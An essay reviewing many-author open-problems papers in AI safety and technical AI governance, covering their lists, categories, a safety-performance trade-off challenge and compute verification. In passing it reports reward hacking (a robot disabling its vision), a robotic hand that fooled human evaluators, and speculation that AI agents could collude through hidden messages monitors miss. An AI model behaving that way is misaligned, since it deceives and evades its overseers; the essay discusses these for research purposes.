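# The many-author open-problems papers of 2024 in AI safety and technical AI governance

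## What an open-problems paper is and where the form came from

An open-problems paper, or compendium, is a research paper whose main product is an organised list of unanswered questions. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping artificial intelligence (AI) systems from doing harm, have written such papers since the mid-2010s, and in 2024 several large groups published very long ones.

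Open-problems papers are easy to confuse with recommendation reports and position papers. A recommendation report mainly offers advice to governments, companies or others, and in a position paper researchers argue for one view or approach. The three can be told apart by what a persuaded reader does next. After an open-problems paper, she picks a question and works on it, and after a recommendation report, she changes a rule, a budget or a product. After a position paper, she may have nothing to do beyond agreeing. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advanced AI governance*, an earlier literature review, made a similar distinction by dividing its subject into problems, options and proposals.

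Three papers from 2024 show the difference. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) compiles research questions about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and describes itself as "a call to action for machine learning researchers". *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) compiles questions about the technical side of governing AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is a position paper that argues for one family of approaches to safety. All three first appeared as preprints, which are papers posted publicly before peer review or without it.

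| Paper | Preprint | Authors | Main product | Intended reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues | April 2024 | 42 | List of research questions on language models | Machine-learning and language-processing researchers, above all newcomers |
| Dalrymple and colleagues | May 2024 | 17 | Argument for one family of approaches | None named in the introduction |
| Reuel and colleagues | July 2024 | 33 (journal version) | List of open technical problems in governance | Technical researchers and research funders |

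The labels reflect each document's main product, because nearly all of them mix types. Dalrymple and colleagues also describe the main technical obstacles to their own approach, and those passages would fit in a list of open problems. Reuel and colleagues avoid "taking a normative position" on whether any governance proposal is desirable, but they attach a two-page policy brief.

### Alignment, assurance and governance

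Anwar and colleagues define alignment narrowly. They call a system aligned when it is trying to behave as some human intends, and they take that human to be the system's developer, though they could have chosen the user. An aligned system can still do the wrong thing if it lacks the ability to do the right one. They define safety separately, counting a system as safe to the extent that it is unlikely to contribute to unplanned, undesirable harm. They point out that a developer with bad intentions could use alignment to make a system more dangerous.

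Assurance is any way of providing evidence that a system is safe or aligned. It includes tests of behaviour, explanations of what happens inside the model, general scientific understanding of such models, and a developer's adherence to responsible practices. A system could in principle be perfectly safe and still lack assurance, if nobody could show that it was safe.

Reuel and colleagues define AI governance as the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. Technical AI governance is the technical analysis and tools that support this. It would include a method for verifying what data a company trained a model on, but not the law requiring the company to submit to the check, which is non-technical governance.

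### The earlier lists, 2016 to 2023

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and four colleagues listed five problems for researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Much of the public discussion at the time concerned superintelligent machines, but Amodei and his colleagues thought people could discuss accidents productively without such scenarios. By accidents they meant unintended harm that arises when designers give a system the wrong objective or make mistakes in how it learns. They picked problems that researchers could start experimenting on immediately.

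An imaginary office-cleaning robot illustrates the five:

- The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quicker way to clean (negative side effects).
- It disables its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking).
- It has to tell a stray sweet wrapper from a stray phone, though it can only rarely ask people what they have lost (scalable oversight).
- It puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet while trying out mopping strategies (safe exploration).
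- It takes habits learned in an office onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

For side effects, for example, an obvious remedy is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, using the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the present state of the world, *s*ᵢ, and the state at the start, *s*₀. Amodei and colleagues point out that such a robot would also resist changes from every other source, including people's actions. The penalty could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened had the robot done nothing, but doing nothing is a poor baseline for a robot that is halfway through carrying a heavy box. They go through other candidates in the same way and propose experiments. Roughly speaking, a worry becomes an open problem once somebody has written down the natural solutions and shown where each one fails.

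Amodei and colleagues left policy and economics to others, though they said they strongly supported such work. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, covered many of those topics in *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018). While still writing it, he described it in the 80,000 Hours interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* as a document that "systematizes the questions". It groups them into three clusters: the technical landscape, meaning the technology's inputs, possibilities and constraints; politics among firms, governments and publics; and what ideal governance would look like.

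The abstract of Dafoe's talk at Stanford's CISAC, *Governing the AI Revolution*, includes questions as broad as who the relevant actors are, what their interests are, and how they can avoid an international arms race. Experiments can't settle questions like these, and few doctoral students could finish one. Dafoe was writing for researchers too, but he was trying to create a field, since by his account scholarly attention to the subject was still negligible. GovAI, the centre he directed, called the agenda the most comprehensive attempt to date to introduce researchers to the field and orient them. GovAI was praising its own work, but it described the agenda's purpose well enough.

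Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, returned to machine learning (the "ML" of the title). Two of the four, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also signed the 2016 list. They named four problems:

- robustness, or withstanding attacks and very unusual events
- monitoring, or detecting misuse and unexpected behaviour
- alignment
- systemic safety, which concerns the surroundings in which people run these systems

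The number of problems fell from five to four, but the problems were broader. The four headings cover fourteen narrower topics, nearly all with a motivation and a set of research directions.

Much of the robustness and alignment material extends the 2016 list. One addition concerned unplanned abilities that appear in large models. GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, learned to do arithmetic as it was scaled up, though nobody had explicitly taught it to. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that it is hard to deploy a model safely without knowing what it can do. The other addition was systemic safety, which they illustrated with cyberattacks and bad decisions by the institutions in charge of AI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also finds the later list wider in scope, because it covers monitoring and systemic effects. The 2021 definition of alignment was more ambitious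 than the one Anwar and colleagues used three years later. It meant building models that represent human values and pursue them safely, while the later definition only requires a system to try to do what its developer wants.

The 2021 list was openly meant to recruit researchers. In a comment carried by the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks wrote that the problems needed the effort of thousands of researchers and that over a third of the machine-learning research community ought to work on safety. The intended audience also affected the list's content. Hendrycks and a co-author later explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that many academic readers would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity or permanently cripples its prospects. They then revisited many of the same research areas in terms of that risk. Such a list therefore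 reflects what its writers thought their readers would accept, as well as what is unknown.

By 2023 the form had narrowed to a single technique. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) examined the main method companies then used to turn raw language models into usable assistants. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, has three steps. People judge a model's outputs, typically by saying which of two they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. They then adjust the original model so that the reward model scores its outputs highly.

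The 32 authors described 23 challenges and judged how solvable each one was, which the earlier lists had not done. They called 13 tractable, meaning that better methods within RLHF could deal with them, and 10 fundamental, meaning that overcoming them would take a method that was no longer RLHF. In one tractable case, a robotic hand learned to move into the evaluators' line of sight, where it seemed to be reaching for an object. The evaluators saw only flat images, so they could not tell the difference. Developers can fix that by showing evaluators more. One fundamental challenge is that people judge difficult work badly even with plenty of time. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, evaluators with no time limit missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries.

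A simple calculation illustrates another of the fundamental challenges. Suppose an evaluator always values type A actions at 1. Type B actions are worth 10, but the evaluator recognises this only 40% of the time and otherwise values them at 0. The average recorded value of B is 0.4 × 10 = 4, four times that of A. But A wins 60% of head-to-head comparisons, so a system that learns only from comparisons will conclude that A is better.

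The sorting is not entirely convincing, and the paper itself calls the boundary soft and several of the cases marginal. It describes one challenge, that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society, as a limitation of alignment in general, so that challenge tells a reader little about RLHF in particular. The paper was written for industry practitioners as well as researchers, and it also sets out what companies should disclose about their training, such as how they selected evaluators and what their audits found. That part somewhat resembles a recommendation report, although the paper declares more specific policy prescriptions beyond its scope.

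### Why researchers wanted new lists in 2024

Seven of the people who wrote the RLHF paper also co-wrote *Foundational Challenges* the following year, so the later list grew partly out of the earlier one. Anwar and colleagues say they wrote it because large language models were a break with what came before. They say that several earlier efforts, including the 2016 and 2021 lists, do not discuss many of the alignment, safety and assurance problems that language models bring. Only one of the earlier works they name was exclusively about language models, and it covered only the accidental misspecification of objectives.

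The claim is about half right. Hendrycks and colleagues had already written about unplanned abilities in GPT-3 and about attackers who plant poisoned text on the web for future models to learn from. They had also suggested that careful prompting might one day get a model to produce bomb-making instructions. But neither the 2016 list, whose standard example was a cleaning robot, nor the 2021 list has a heading for how a language model learns a new task from examples in its prompt, or for how agents built on language models interact.

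Reuel and colleagues start from the problem that governments were taking many actions on AI but often lacked the technical tools to carry out their proposals. Their example is watermarking, in which a developer places a signal in AI-generated content that people cannot perceive but a program can detect. The idea had gained ground with policymakers, and they cite documents from the European Union, the White House, the G7 and the British government. But it was unclear whether current methods could do what those policymakers wanted, or whether the methods would still work as AI improved. Watermarking tools existed, but officials were relying on them to be more reliable than anyone had shown them to be.

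Dafoe's agenda offered limited help with this because it dealt mainly with social and political matters such as inequality, lost jobs, shifts in national power and races between developers. Reuel and colleagues treat such work as the reason technical answers are needed, and their own list as a narrower extension of it. Where a policy document names accountability as a goal, they want researchers to work out how an outsider could verify an audit and how to trace the sources of a model's training data.

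## How Foundational Challenges builds its list

*Foundational Challenges* lists 18 challenges, breaks each into sub-challenges, and groups 214 numbered research questions under those. The main text is about 100 pages long, and the rest of the document is references.

### What got onto the list

Anwar and colleagues call a challenge foundational if it would be very hard to assure the safety and alignment of language models without overcoming it. Many problems would meet that definition, so they gave priority to challenges that were also unambiguous (meaning not speculative), ready for research, and closely relevant to harms from current or imminent language models.

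These conditions sometimes conflict, since harms from future models are harder to establish than harms people can already observe. One sub-challenge concerns collusion between AI agents, systems that use a language model to carry out tasks with little supervision. Anwar and colleagues suggest that language models could eventually exchange hidden messages that no monitor would detect. That possibility seems worth studying early, but it is at least partly speculative. For challenges they did consider speculative, they refer readers to other works, including one co-written by David Krueger of the University of Cambridge, the last author of *Foundational Challenges*. The introduction does not explain how the group applied the conditions, such as whether anyone voted on or scored candidates.

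### Three categories and 214 questions

| Category | Challenges | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific understanding | 7: how models learn from their prompts; what they can do; what changes as they grow; how they reason; agents; groups of agents; trade-offs between safety and performance | 1–68 |
| Development and deployment methods | 6: initial training; later adjustment; evaluation; explaining what models do; attacks through prompts; attacks through training data | 69–131 |
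| Sociotechnical challenges | 5: whose values to build in; misuse; untrustworthy systems; social and economic disruption; governance | 132–214 |

Anwar and colleagues defend the first category by contrasting language models with bridges, aircraft and nuclear reactors. Engineers can vouch for those because they understand the physics. Language models behave in ways that nobody designed, so testing their behaviour may not be enough without some understanding of what causes it. The second category covers the techniques developers already use to train, test and secure models, and the shortcomings of those techniques.

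The sociotechnical category covers problems that mainly need expertise from outside AI, and in which the model can't sensibly be separated from the people, companies and politics around it. For each of the five challenges, Anwar and colleagues name fields that could help, such as law, economics, journalism and game theory for governance. This category has the fewest challenges but the most questions, 83 of the 214. Governance accounts for 34 of them, about as many as the next two largest challenges combined.

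Every challenge has a similar layout. Anwar and colleagues explain the background and existing research under each sub-challenge, suggest where to go next, and finish with a short summary and the numbered questions. Each challenge is self-contained, so a student can read one without reading the other 17. On the paper's website, they also label nearly every question with the sub-challenge it came from, so a reader can trace a question back to the literature.

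Each question in Foundational Challenges is meant to be roughly the size of a graduate thesis, though the paper says that many could be studied more exhaustively. In practice the sizes vary widely. One question is whether a model that has started to comply with a harmful request can still change course, which a student could test with a modest set of experiments. Another is whether governing bodies should try to moderate the pace of AI progress, a debate that a thesis could contribute to but would not settle. Most of the very broad questions are in the sociotechnical category, so its 83 questions don't really amount to 83 projects like those in the technical categories.

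### What the definitions leave out

Anwar and colleagues define alignment in terms of the developer's intentions to simplify the discussion. They acknowledge that this definition leaves out disagreement between developers and other stakeholders, which they call a very important issue, and that it does not directly concern the system's effects on the world once it is in use.

Foundational Challenges defines safety to include how people deploy and use a system as well as its technical properties. The definition excludes intentional harm and gives no criteria for what counts as harm.

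The list is broader than these definitions. One of the sociotechnical challenges is misuse, including disinformation, cyberattacks and weapons, and most of that is intentional harm. Another concerns whose values a model should have, and drops the assumption about developers. Developers commonly say they want models to be helpful, harmless and honest. Anwar and colleagues say that developers concentrate in practice on the first two, because honesty takes more resources to evaluate, and call this a technical lottery, in which the values that are easy to build in win. They also cite research in which models' responses to psychological tasks most closely resembled those of people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

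Under the definitions in Foundational Challenges, a model could be perfectly aligned while imposing a small group's values on everybody else. The definitions work well enough for most of the technical challenges. The sociotechnical challenges are included partly to cover what the definitions omit, so the definitions alone give too narrow an idea of the paper's subject.

### One challenge from top to bottom

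The seventh challenge is that researchers poorly understand the trade-offs between safety and performance. Such trade-offs are common in engineering. For example, an industrial plant controller that can withstand the worst possible disturbances will usually perform less well on an average day. Similarly, training a language model assistant to be more harmless may make it less helpful. If designers knew how much performance they were giving up for how much safety, they could make better choices for sensitive uses, and policymakers could set better standards.

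Anwar and colleagues divide the challenge into four sub-challenges, beginning with measurement. Developers mostly treat safety as harmlessness, which they assess by having people or programs try to provoke harmful answers. But a safe system might also need to be transparent, accept correction, or cope with unfamiliar situations. Harmlessness was an idea for chatbots, and it may not suit agents that act on their own.

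Comparing the safety of two models is harder still. One popular method, the Elo rating, comes from chess and turns many pairwise comparisons into a single score for each model. Suppose human judges prefer model A to B 60% of the time, B to C 60% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. No set of scores can represent all three preferences, because any ranking contradicts at least one of them. Anwar and colleagues cite evidence that human evaluations of language models do sometimes violate the ordering that Elo assumes, and that the ratings become unreliable when models are closely matched. In question 63, they ask how to measure safety and performance in ways that represent real use, and whether Elo ratings are valid for comparing models' safety at all.

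The next sub-challenge is to separate safety from performance. A model with enough knowledge of biology to be a good research assistant might also help somebody make a biological weapon. Developers could restrict what the model has access to, but users may find ways around that. Developers could also try to build what Anwar and colleagues call "savants", models that excel in some fields and have no knowledge of dangerous ones, though removing the dangerous knowledge might damage other abilities. Anwar and colleagues think of these measures as knobs a designer can turn. Another knob is how much freedom an agent has. An agent that must follow a prescribed method can't find an inventive solution, but is also less likely to produce an unpleasant surprise. Question 64 is which knobs are useful, and question 65 is whether savants are possible.

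Safety and performance each have many dimensions, so there are many trade-offs between them. The trade-offs may differ between a model that assists a doctor and a general chatbot that the public consults about symptoms. It also matters whether customers can retrain a model or only query it, and developers face further choices at each stage of building it, such as how aggressively to filter its training text. Anwar and colleagues want someone to survey these trade-offs. Question 66 is which ones matter most, in the sense of creating strong incentives to sacrifice safety. Question 67 is how the trade-offs change with the setting, and in particular how they differ between agents and assistants.

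The last sub-challenge, which leads to question 68, is to find out what causes the trade-offs and whether better methods could remove them. Anwar and colleagues cite mixed evidence. Researchers who try to make image-recognition systems resistant to attack have struggled with such trade-offs for years. The developers of Constitutional AI, which trains language models using written principles, reported better safety and performance than with standard training from human feedback. Other researchers argue that making language models safe may require large sacrifices in performance.

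The answer matters because developers compete. Returning to the trade-offs in their discussion of governance, Anwar and colleagues say that most developers might prefer to be careful, but if one accepts more risk to get a better product, the others come under pressure to do the same. Krueger (2023) made a similar argument in an earlier talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*. He said that safety is expensive, for instance when it requires human involvement in decisions, and that it is a common good that companies have too little incentive to invest in. This pressure would be much weaker if research on question 68 showed that the trade-offs were avoidable.

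### The objection to the term

Many researchers call the same problem the alignment tax. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* defines this as the extra cost of ensuring that a system is aligned, compared with building an unaligned one. The cost can be developers' time, computing power or lost performance. It can range from zero, where nobody has any reason to deploy an unaligned system, to so high that aligning the system destroys all its performance. *The case for a negative alignment tax* considers whether the cost could be below zero.

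Anwar and colleagues avoid the term "alignment tax" because they think it conflates safety with alignment and suggests that a developer who pays the tax will get alignment in return.

It is debatable whether their own term is any better on the second count. Anwar and Krueger announced the paper in June 2024 on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers in the field. One reader there agreed that "safety-performance trade-offs" was an improvement but thought it shared one of the main faults of "alignment tax". The reader would have preferred a phrase about trading performance against a lower bound on risk. The difference seems to be that giving up performance makes a lower level of risk possible but doesn't guarantee it. People who hear of a trade-off will tend to assume that a developer who gives up performance gets safety in return.

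The reader claimed only that most people will imagine this by default, not that the term logically implies it. The reader worried about people working on governance, most of whom will never read the papers that contain the caveats, but did not think the issue mattered for the safety of language models in the near term.

Krueger called this a really interesting point. He said he had introduced the term in slides that used a paperweight as an example of an "AI system" that maximises safety. He still thought the term was more or less acceptable but hoped somebody would find a better one.

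The paperweight shows that a system with no abilities is safe, but that doesn't answer the objection, which matters for systems people would want to use. A regulator might persuade a company to accept a somewhat weaker product and get no extra safety, because nobody knew how to turn the lost performance into safety. The second criticism of "alignment tax" in Foundational Challenges therefore also applies, though less strongly, to the paper's own phrase.

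### Who the list is for

In the announcement, Anwar and Krueger described their typical intended reader as a first-year PhD student new to language model safety. The technical parts of the paper assume about that much knowledge. Anwar and Krueger also told the forum, where many members work on existential risk, that the agenda was not focused on existential safety, though Krueger believed the two overlapped considerably and increasingly.

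After the success of large language models, many academics felt that worthwhile research now took enormous resources and that only companies could do it. Anwar and colleagues wrote the paper partly to rebut this view, and they argue that academics can still contribute to safety and alignment. They also recommend the paper to people who care little about safety but want interesting problems to work on.

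This audience probably explains a lot about the conditions for inclusion. A new student needs a problem that other researchers recognise as real and that she can start on now. An agenda that began from the worst possible outcomes might have picked different problems, including some that no student could start on. Hendrycks and his co-authors had adapted to academic readers in a similar way in 2021.

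### The warning against a narrow technical focus

Anwar and colleagues describe several limitations of their list, which they do not claim is exhaustive. It covers only language models and systems built on them, which leaves out systems such as recommenders and image generators. They deliberately omitted some research directions, such as provably or verifiably safe AI systems, a subject close to the one Dalrymple and colleagues took up. Their discussion of governance leans towards the United States, Europe and China. They also expect the list to become outdated, because some challenges may disappear as models improve and others may change so much that the suggested research no longer helps.

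Foundational Challenges counts 13 of its 18 challenges as fully technical, and in the other five it favours the aspects that research could address. But it warns that "an excessively narrow technical focus is itself a critical challenge" to responsible development, and says the sociotechnical problems would remain even if researchers solved every technical problem on the list.

Raji and Dobbe had already criticised the 2016 list on these grounds in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024). That list, by Amodei and colleagues, treated accidents as cases where a system departs from what its designer intended. Raji and Dobbe took three of its five problems, found a real failure that seemed to match each one, and examined what had gone wrong.

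For safe exploration they used two fatal car crashes. In March 2018 an experimental Uber vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, after its software failed to identify her as she crossed outside a crosswalk. In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a truck in Florida because the system did not distinguish the truck's white side from the sky. Journalists concentrated on these engineering failures, but failures were to be expected, since both companies were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated, put more emphasis on the drivers and how they were monitored. Uber's managers could check on their test drivers afterwards but rarely did, and the Board blamed an "inadequate safety culture". The Tesla driver could have taken over at any time, but he had come to rely too much on the automation, and the car's way of checking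 that he was engaged did not work well enough.

Raji and Dobbe illustrate negative side effects with Netflix, which released subscribers' data for a public contest to improve its recommendations. Researchers showed how to de-anonymize the data, and a class action followed. The harm was a side effect of a contest that benefited Netflix, and Raji and Dobbe doubt that the company would have compromised so readily without American law's unusually strong protection of video records. They add that building AI can cause harm before any system acts, for instance to the poorly paid workers who label disturbing material for training.

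Raji and Dobbe's example for scalable oversight is IBM Watson's cancer adviser, on which a Houston hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept the system from using patient records, so it learned from official guidelines and published studies instead. Raji and Dobbe say that it could not adapt when a new drug, approved on results from only 55 patients, overturned the guidelines for lung cancer, and that the programme shut down as a result. But they date the drug to 2018 and cite a 2017 article for the shutdown, so the chronology does not quite work. Their broader point, that the substitute data served doctors badly, does not depend on the order of these events.

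The three cases show that a list of technical problems can describe an accident accurately and still omit its main cause. Because they were chosen to make an argument, they can't establish how often AI failures have social causes.

*Foundational Challenges* covers much of what Raji and Dobbe found missing. Anwar and colleagues discuss overreliance at some length, including users who stop checking a model's answers and users who follow an answer that contradicts what they know. They point out that people get used to disclaimers and stop noticing them, which is similar to the Tesla driver's situation. A sub-challenge on corporate power covers lobbying and the number of academics who have taken money from large technology companies. Question 187 is about how to give marginalised groups a say in governance, and question 209 is about how to defend the rights of data workers. None of these topics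 has a heading in the 2016 list.

The Uber crash fits less well. Raji and Dobbe wanted researchers to consider the engineering mistakes people make while building, testing and maintaining a system, but none of the 18 challenges is about those or about a company's safety culture. Anwar and colleagues do count adherence to responsible practices as a kind of assurance, and they suggest that auditors examine how companies develop and deploy models. Raji and Dobbe also wanted researchers to derive safety problems from case studies of real failures. Anwar and colleagues mention some real failures, such as the American lawyer who filed a brief citing a case that ChatGPT had invented, but mostly to illustrate problems they had drawn from the research literature.

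*Foundational Challenges* also gives social problems a category of their own, a choice open to criticism. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) argues that practitioners must learn to anticipate sociotechnical risks as an integral part of building AI systems. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which Dobbe co-wrote, similarly objects that technical safety proposals tend to treat safety as a matter of design, operating conditions or the experience of end users. Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes a similar argument in response to the International AI Safety Report, a government-backed review of the science. Anwar and colleagues largely concede the point. They say that they used a separate section to make the paper easier to navigate, but that this oversimplifies how the challenges connect and that they could instead have discussed the social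 issues throughout the paper.

The challenge on trade-offs shows what the separation leaves out. Netflix faced a trade-off between performance and safety in which the company stood to gain from more accurate recommendations, while its subscribers bore the risk to their privacy. The six questions on trade-offs cover how to measure, adjust and explain them, and question 66 concerns the incentives to sacrifice safety. None covers who should decide how much safety to give up, or whether the people who would be harmed are the same ones who benefit. A student who took up the challenge as written, and skipped the governance section as the reading advice allows, could finish a good thesis without considering either.

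## How Open Problems in Technical AI Governance sorts its problems

Reuel and colleagues chose the problems in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* because people who govern AI would need the answers. A student can work on most of the technical challenges in Anwar and colleagues' *Foundational Challenges* without thinking much about governance. *Open Problems* lists 101 numbered example questions, about half as many as *Foundational Challenges*, and sorts them by what a governing body must be able to do and which part of AI development it must do it for.

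### Three uses for technical work

Reuel and colleagues define technical AI governance by its purpose, so a cryptographer, a chip designer and someone who writes tests for chatbots could all be doing it if their work helps people govern AI. The paper lists three ways such work can help: identifying where governance is needed, informing decisions about it, and enhancing the options available.

Researchers identify a need for governance by making AI and its development more visible. In 2023, for example, Stanford researchers found links to child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. The dataset had billions of entries, too many to read through, so somebody had to work out how to search it before anyone else could decide what to do about it.

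Researchers inform decisions when policymakers have several options and the efficacy of those options may depend on technical details, as Ben Bucknall put it when he presented the work of Reuel and colleagues in July 2024. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Legislators could instead have relied entirely on tests of what models can do. A fixed threshold works less well if developers keep learning to get the same performance from fewer calculations, because capable models will then fall below it. Researchers can measure how fast the required number of calculations is falling.

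Enhancing governance means supplying the tools for carrying out or enforcing a policy. For example, a threshold like the European one depends heavily on developers reporting their own calculations honestly. A method for checking those reports would let regulators do something they can't do now, and much of the paper is about tools of this sort.

One project can do more than one of these things. An engineer who tries to build a checking method and finds that it can't work still informs the people who planned to rely on it.

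### Six capacities and four targets

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* sorts its problems by capacity and target. A capacity is something a governing body, or someone acting for it, needs to be able to do. The speaker in *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, another talk about the paper, describes capacities as things "you might want to have as a policymaker". A target is a part of the AI value chain, which runs from the ingredients of a system to its use.

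The four targets are data, compute, models and algorithms, and deployment. Compute means the chips and other hardware used to train and run AI systems. Four of the six capacities apply to all four targets, which makes a grid of 16 cells. The table gives one problem from each cell and the number of example questions for each capacity.

| Capacity | Data | Compute | Models and algorithms | Deployment |
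|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment (29) | Finding harmful material in training data | Telling what kind of work a group of chips is doing | Testing models reliably | Measuring a system's effects on users and society |
| Access (15) | Letting outsiders study a dataset without exposing private information | Giving researchers outside the big companies enough computing power | Letting outsiders examine a model | Letting researchers study records of how people use a system |
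| Verification (24) | Proving which data a developer trained a model on | Checking where chips are and what they are doing | Checking a developer's claims about a model | Telling AI-generated content from other content |
| Security (23) | Stopping people from extracting training data from a model | Preventing tampering with chips | Preventing the theft of models | Detecting attacks on a system in use |

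Assessment means finding out what a model is like, perhaps by testing whether it gives dangerous advice, while verification means checking whether an existing claim about the model, usually from its developer, is true. A company might publish excellent test results, but a regulator would still need to verify that the company had tested the same model it sells.

The other two capacities, operationalization and ecosystem monitoring, apply to all the targets, so they have no cells of their own. Operationalization means turning a principle or legal requirement into something an engineer can carry out. If a law requires a system to be robust, for example, somebody has to decide which tests the system must pass and with what score. Ecosystem monitoring means following trends in AI and their effects, including AI's energy use and supply chains.

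Operationalization has only 3 of the 101 questions and ecosystem monitoring has 7. Every other capacity depends on operationalization to some extent, because a regulator can't assess or verify whether a model is acceptably safe until somebody has decided what that means. But much of that decision is legal or political, and a list of technical questions can cover only the rest. The counts are therefore a poor measure of each capacity's importance, and probably reflect how easily researchers can break each one into technical projects.

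### One cell in full

Verification and compute meet in a cell with two problems: checking where chips are, and checking what their owners do with them.

Governments care about where chips are because of export controls. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but chips are small and valuable, and a buyer in a permitted country can resell them. American officials would like to know where a chip is months or years after its first sale, and they have had no dependable way to find out.

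A server in a known place can work out the maximum distance to a chip by timing its reply. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key in its hardware and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the message has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres and the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem more distant but cannot make it seem closer. This method is better than having the chip report its own position, as a phone does, because the owner could feed it false satellite signals.

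This method has weaknesses. A circle with a radius of 1,500 kilometres covers several countries in most parts of the world, and slow networks make it larger, so inspectors would need many servers near the chips. The owner might also extract the secret key and put it in a device next to the server, so that the device responds in place of a chip on another continent. The method therefore works only if the chip protects its key, a problem that belongs in the cell on the security of compute.

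The other problem in the cell concerns workloads, the computing jobs that a chip's owner runs on it. Rules that depend on the number of calculations in training are hard to enforce unless somebody can check that number. The European threshold is one such rule. Another was an American executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ calculations until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

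A rough calculation shows how hard this would be to check from outside. An Nvidia H100, a leading AI chip when the paper appeared, can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second during training. Reaching 10²⁵ calculations would take one chip 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or 2,900 chips about 100 days. An inspector who found 2,900 busy chips in a data centre would not know whether they were all training one model, training hundreds of small ones for different customers, or answering questions from chatbot users. A developer could also split one training run across several sites, none of which would look large enough to matter.

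The company could hand over its code, data and records, but companies guard these closely, and an inspector would have to trust that the records were genuine. Regulators lack a tool that establishes one fact about a computation, such as its size, and reveals little else.

One candidate is a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that runs a program even the machine's owner can't read or alter. It can also issue a signed statement of what it ran. Such environments exist, but a large training run involves thousands of chips exchanging data, and signing for the whole run is much harder than signing for one chip. In a summary of the paper, Reuel and colleagues describe hardware mechanisms for this and several related purposes as "largely unproven".

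In another approach, the developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training. An inspector then picks some of the intervals at random, repeats the training from one copy to the next, and checks that the results match. If the developer has falsified 5% of the intervals, an inspector who repeats 60 of them will find at least one false interval about 95% of the time, since 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95. However, the same training on the same data can give slightly different results on different chips, so the inspector has to decide how large a difference to accept, and a developer might hide something within that margin. The inspector also can't repeat training that the developer never declared, so this method needs a reliable count of chips as well.

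Reuel and colleagues put six example questions in this cell, numbered 49 to 54. They are more useful to a researcher than a general call for better oversight of computing power, because each piece of the problem has candidate solutions that someone can try to improve or break. The pieces also require different expertise, such as network engineering for timing signals and hardware security for protecting a key.

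### What the grid finds and what it hides

Sorting problems along two dimensions lets a researcher take an idea from one cell and try it in the next. Verification of content, for example, includes watermarks for AI-generated content, which policymakers had already heard of. Moving along the row to data raises the question of whether a company can prove what it trained a model on, and moving to compute raises the questions about chips. Someone listing problems without the grid might have stopped at watermarks.

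A cell can also draw attention to missing research. The cell for security and data covers the risk that people can get a finished model to reveal parts of its training data, which may be private, and Reuel and colleagues point to a gap in the literature there. A reviewer who started from the literature would have found this gap harder to notice, because there would have been no papers to summarise.

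The same method can produce entries that don't quite belong together. In most of the paper, access means that outsiders can see or study something a company controls. In the compute cell, it means that academics and others have enough computing power for their own research. A lack of computing power affects who can scrutinise companies, but solving that problem wouldn't let anyone see what a company does with its chips. The short definition of access in the paper's summary mentions systems and data but not computing power. Without this broader meaning of access, the compute cell would be nearly empty.

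For comparison, Barnard and Robertson's *AI governance and strategy* is a plain list of questions grouped by theme. It explains why each theme might matter for existential risk and describes past work. Barnard and Robertson say that they focus on what seems most important to Nathan Barnard, though they also drew on other people's lists, and that they "prioritise clarity over completeness".

The plain list helps readers decide where to start because one person selected its problems according to what they thought mattered. The grid has wider coverage, and funders can use it without sharing one author's priorities, but it offers much less guidance. It doesn't indicate how much attention each of its 16 cells deserves, though they surely don't all deserve the same amount.

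A short list of problems can be sorted without two dimensions. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, 2026) deals with models whose parameters anyone can download, and groups its 16 challenges under training data, training algorithms, evaluations, deployment and ecosystem monitoring. In the 2024 paper, which Casper also co-wrote, data, algorithms and deployment are targets, while evaluation and monitoring are capacities. Mixing the two does little harm in a list of 16, which a reader can take in at once, but with 101 questions it would make gaps harder to see.

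Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are "neither mutually exclusive nor collectively exhaustive", so some problems belong in several of them and others may belong in none.

Trusted hardware is the clearest example of a problem that spans cells. It appears in six: access to data, access to models, verification of compute, verification of deployment, security of compute and security of models. Its purpose varies by cell, from letting a researcher query a private dataset without copying it to keeping a thief from copying a model. But much of the engineering is the same, so a funder who read one cell at a time would underestimate the case for supporting it. Reuel and colleagues partly correct for this in their summary by treating hardware as a single theme.

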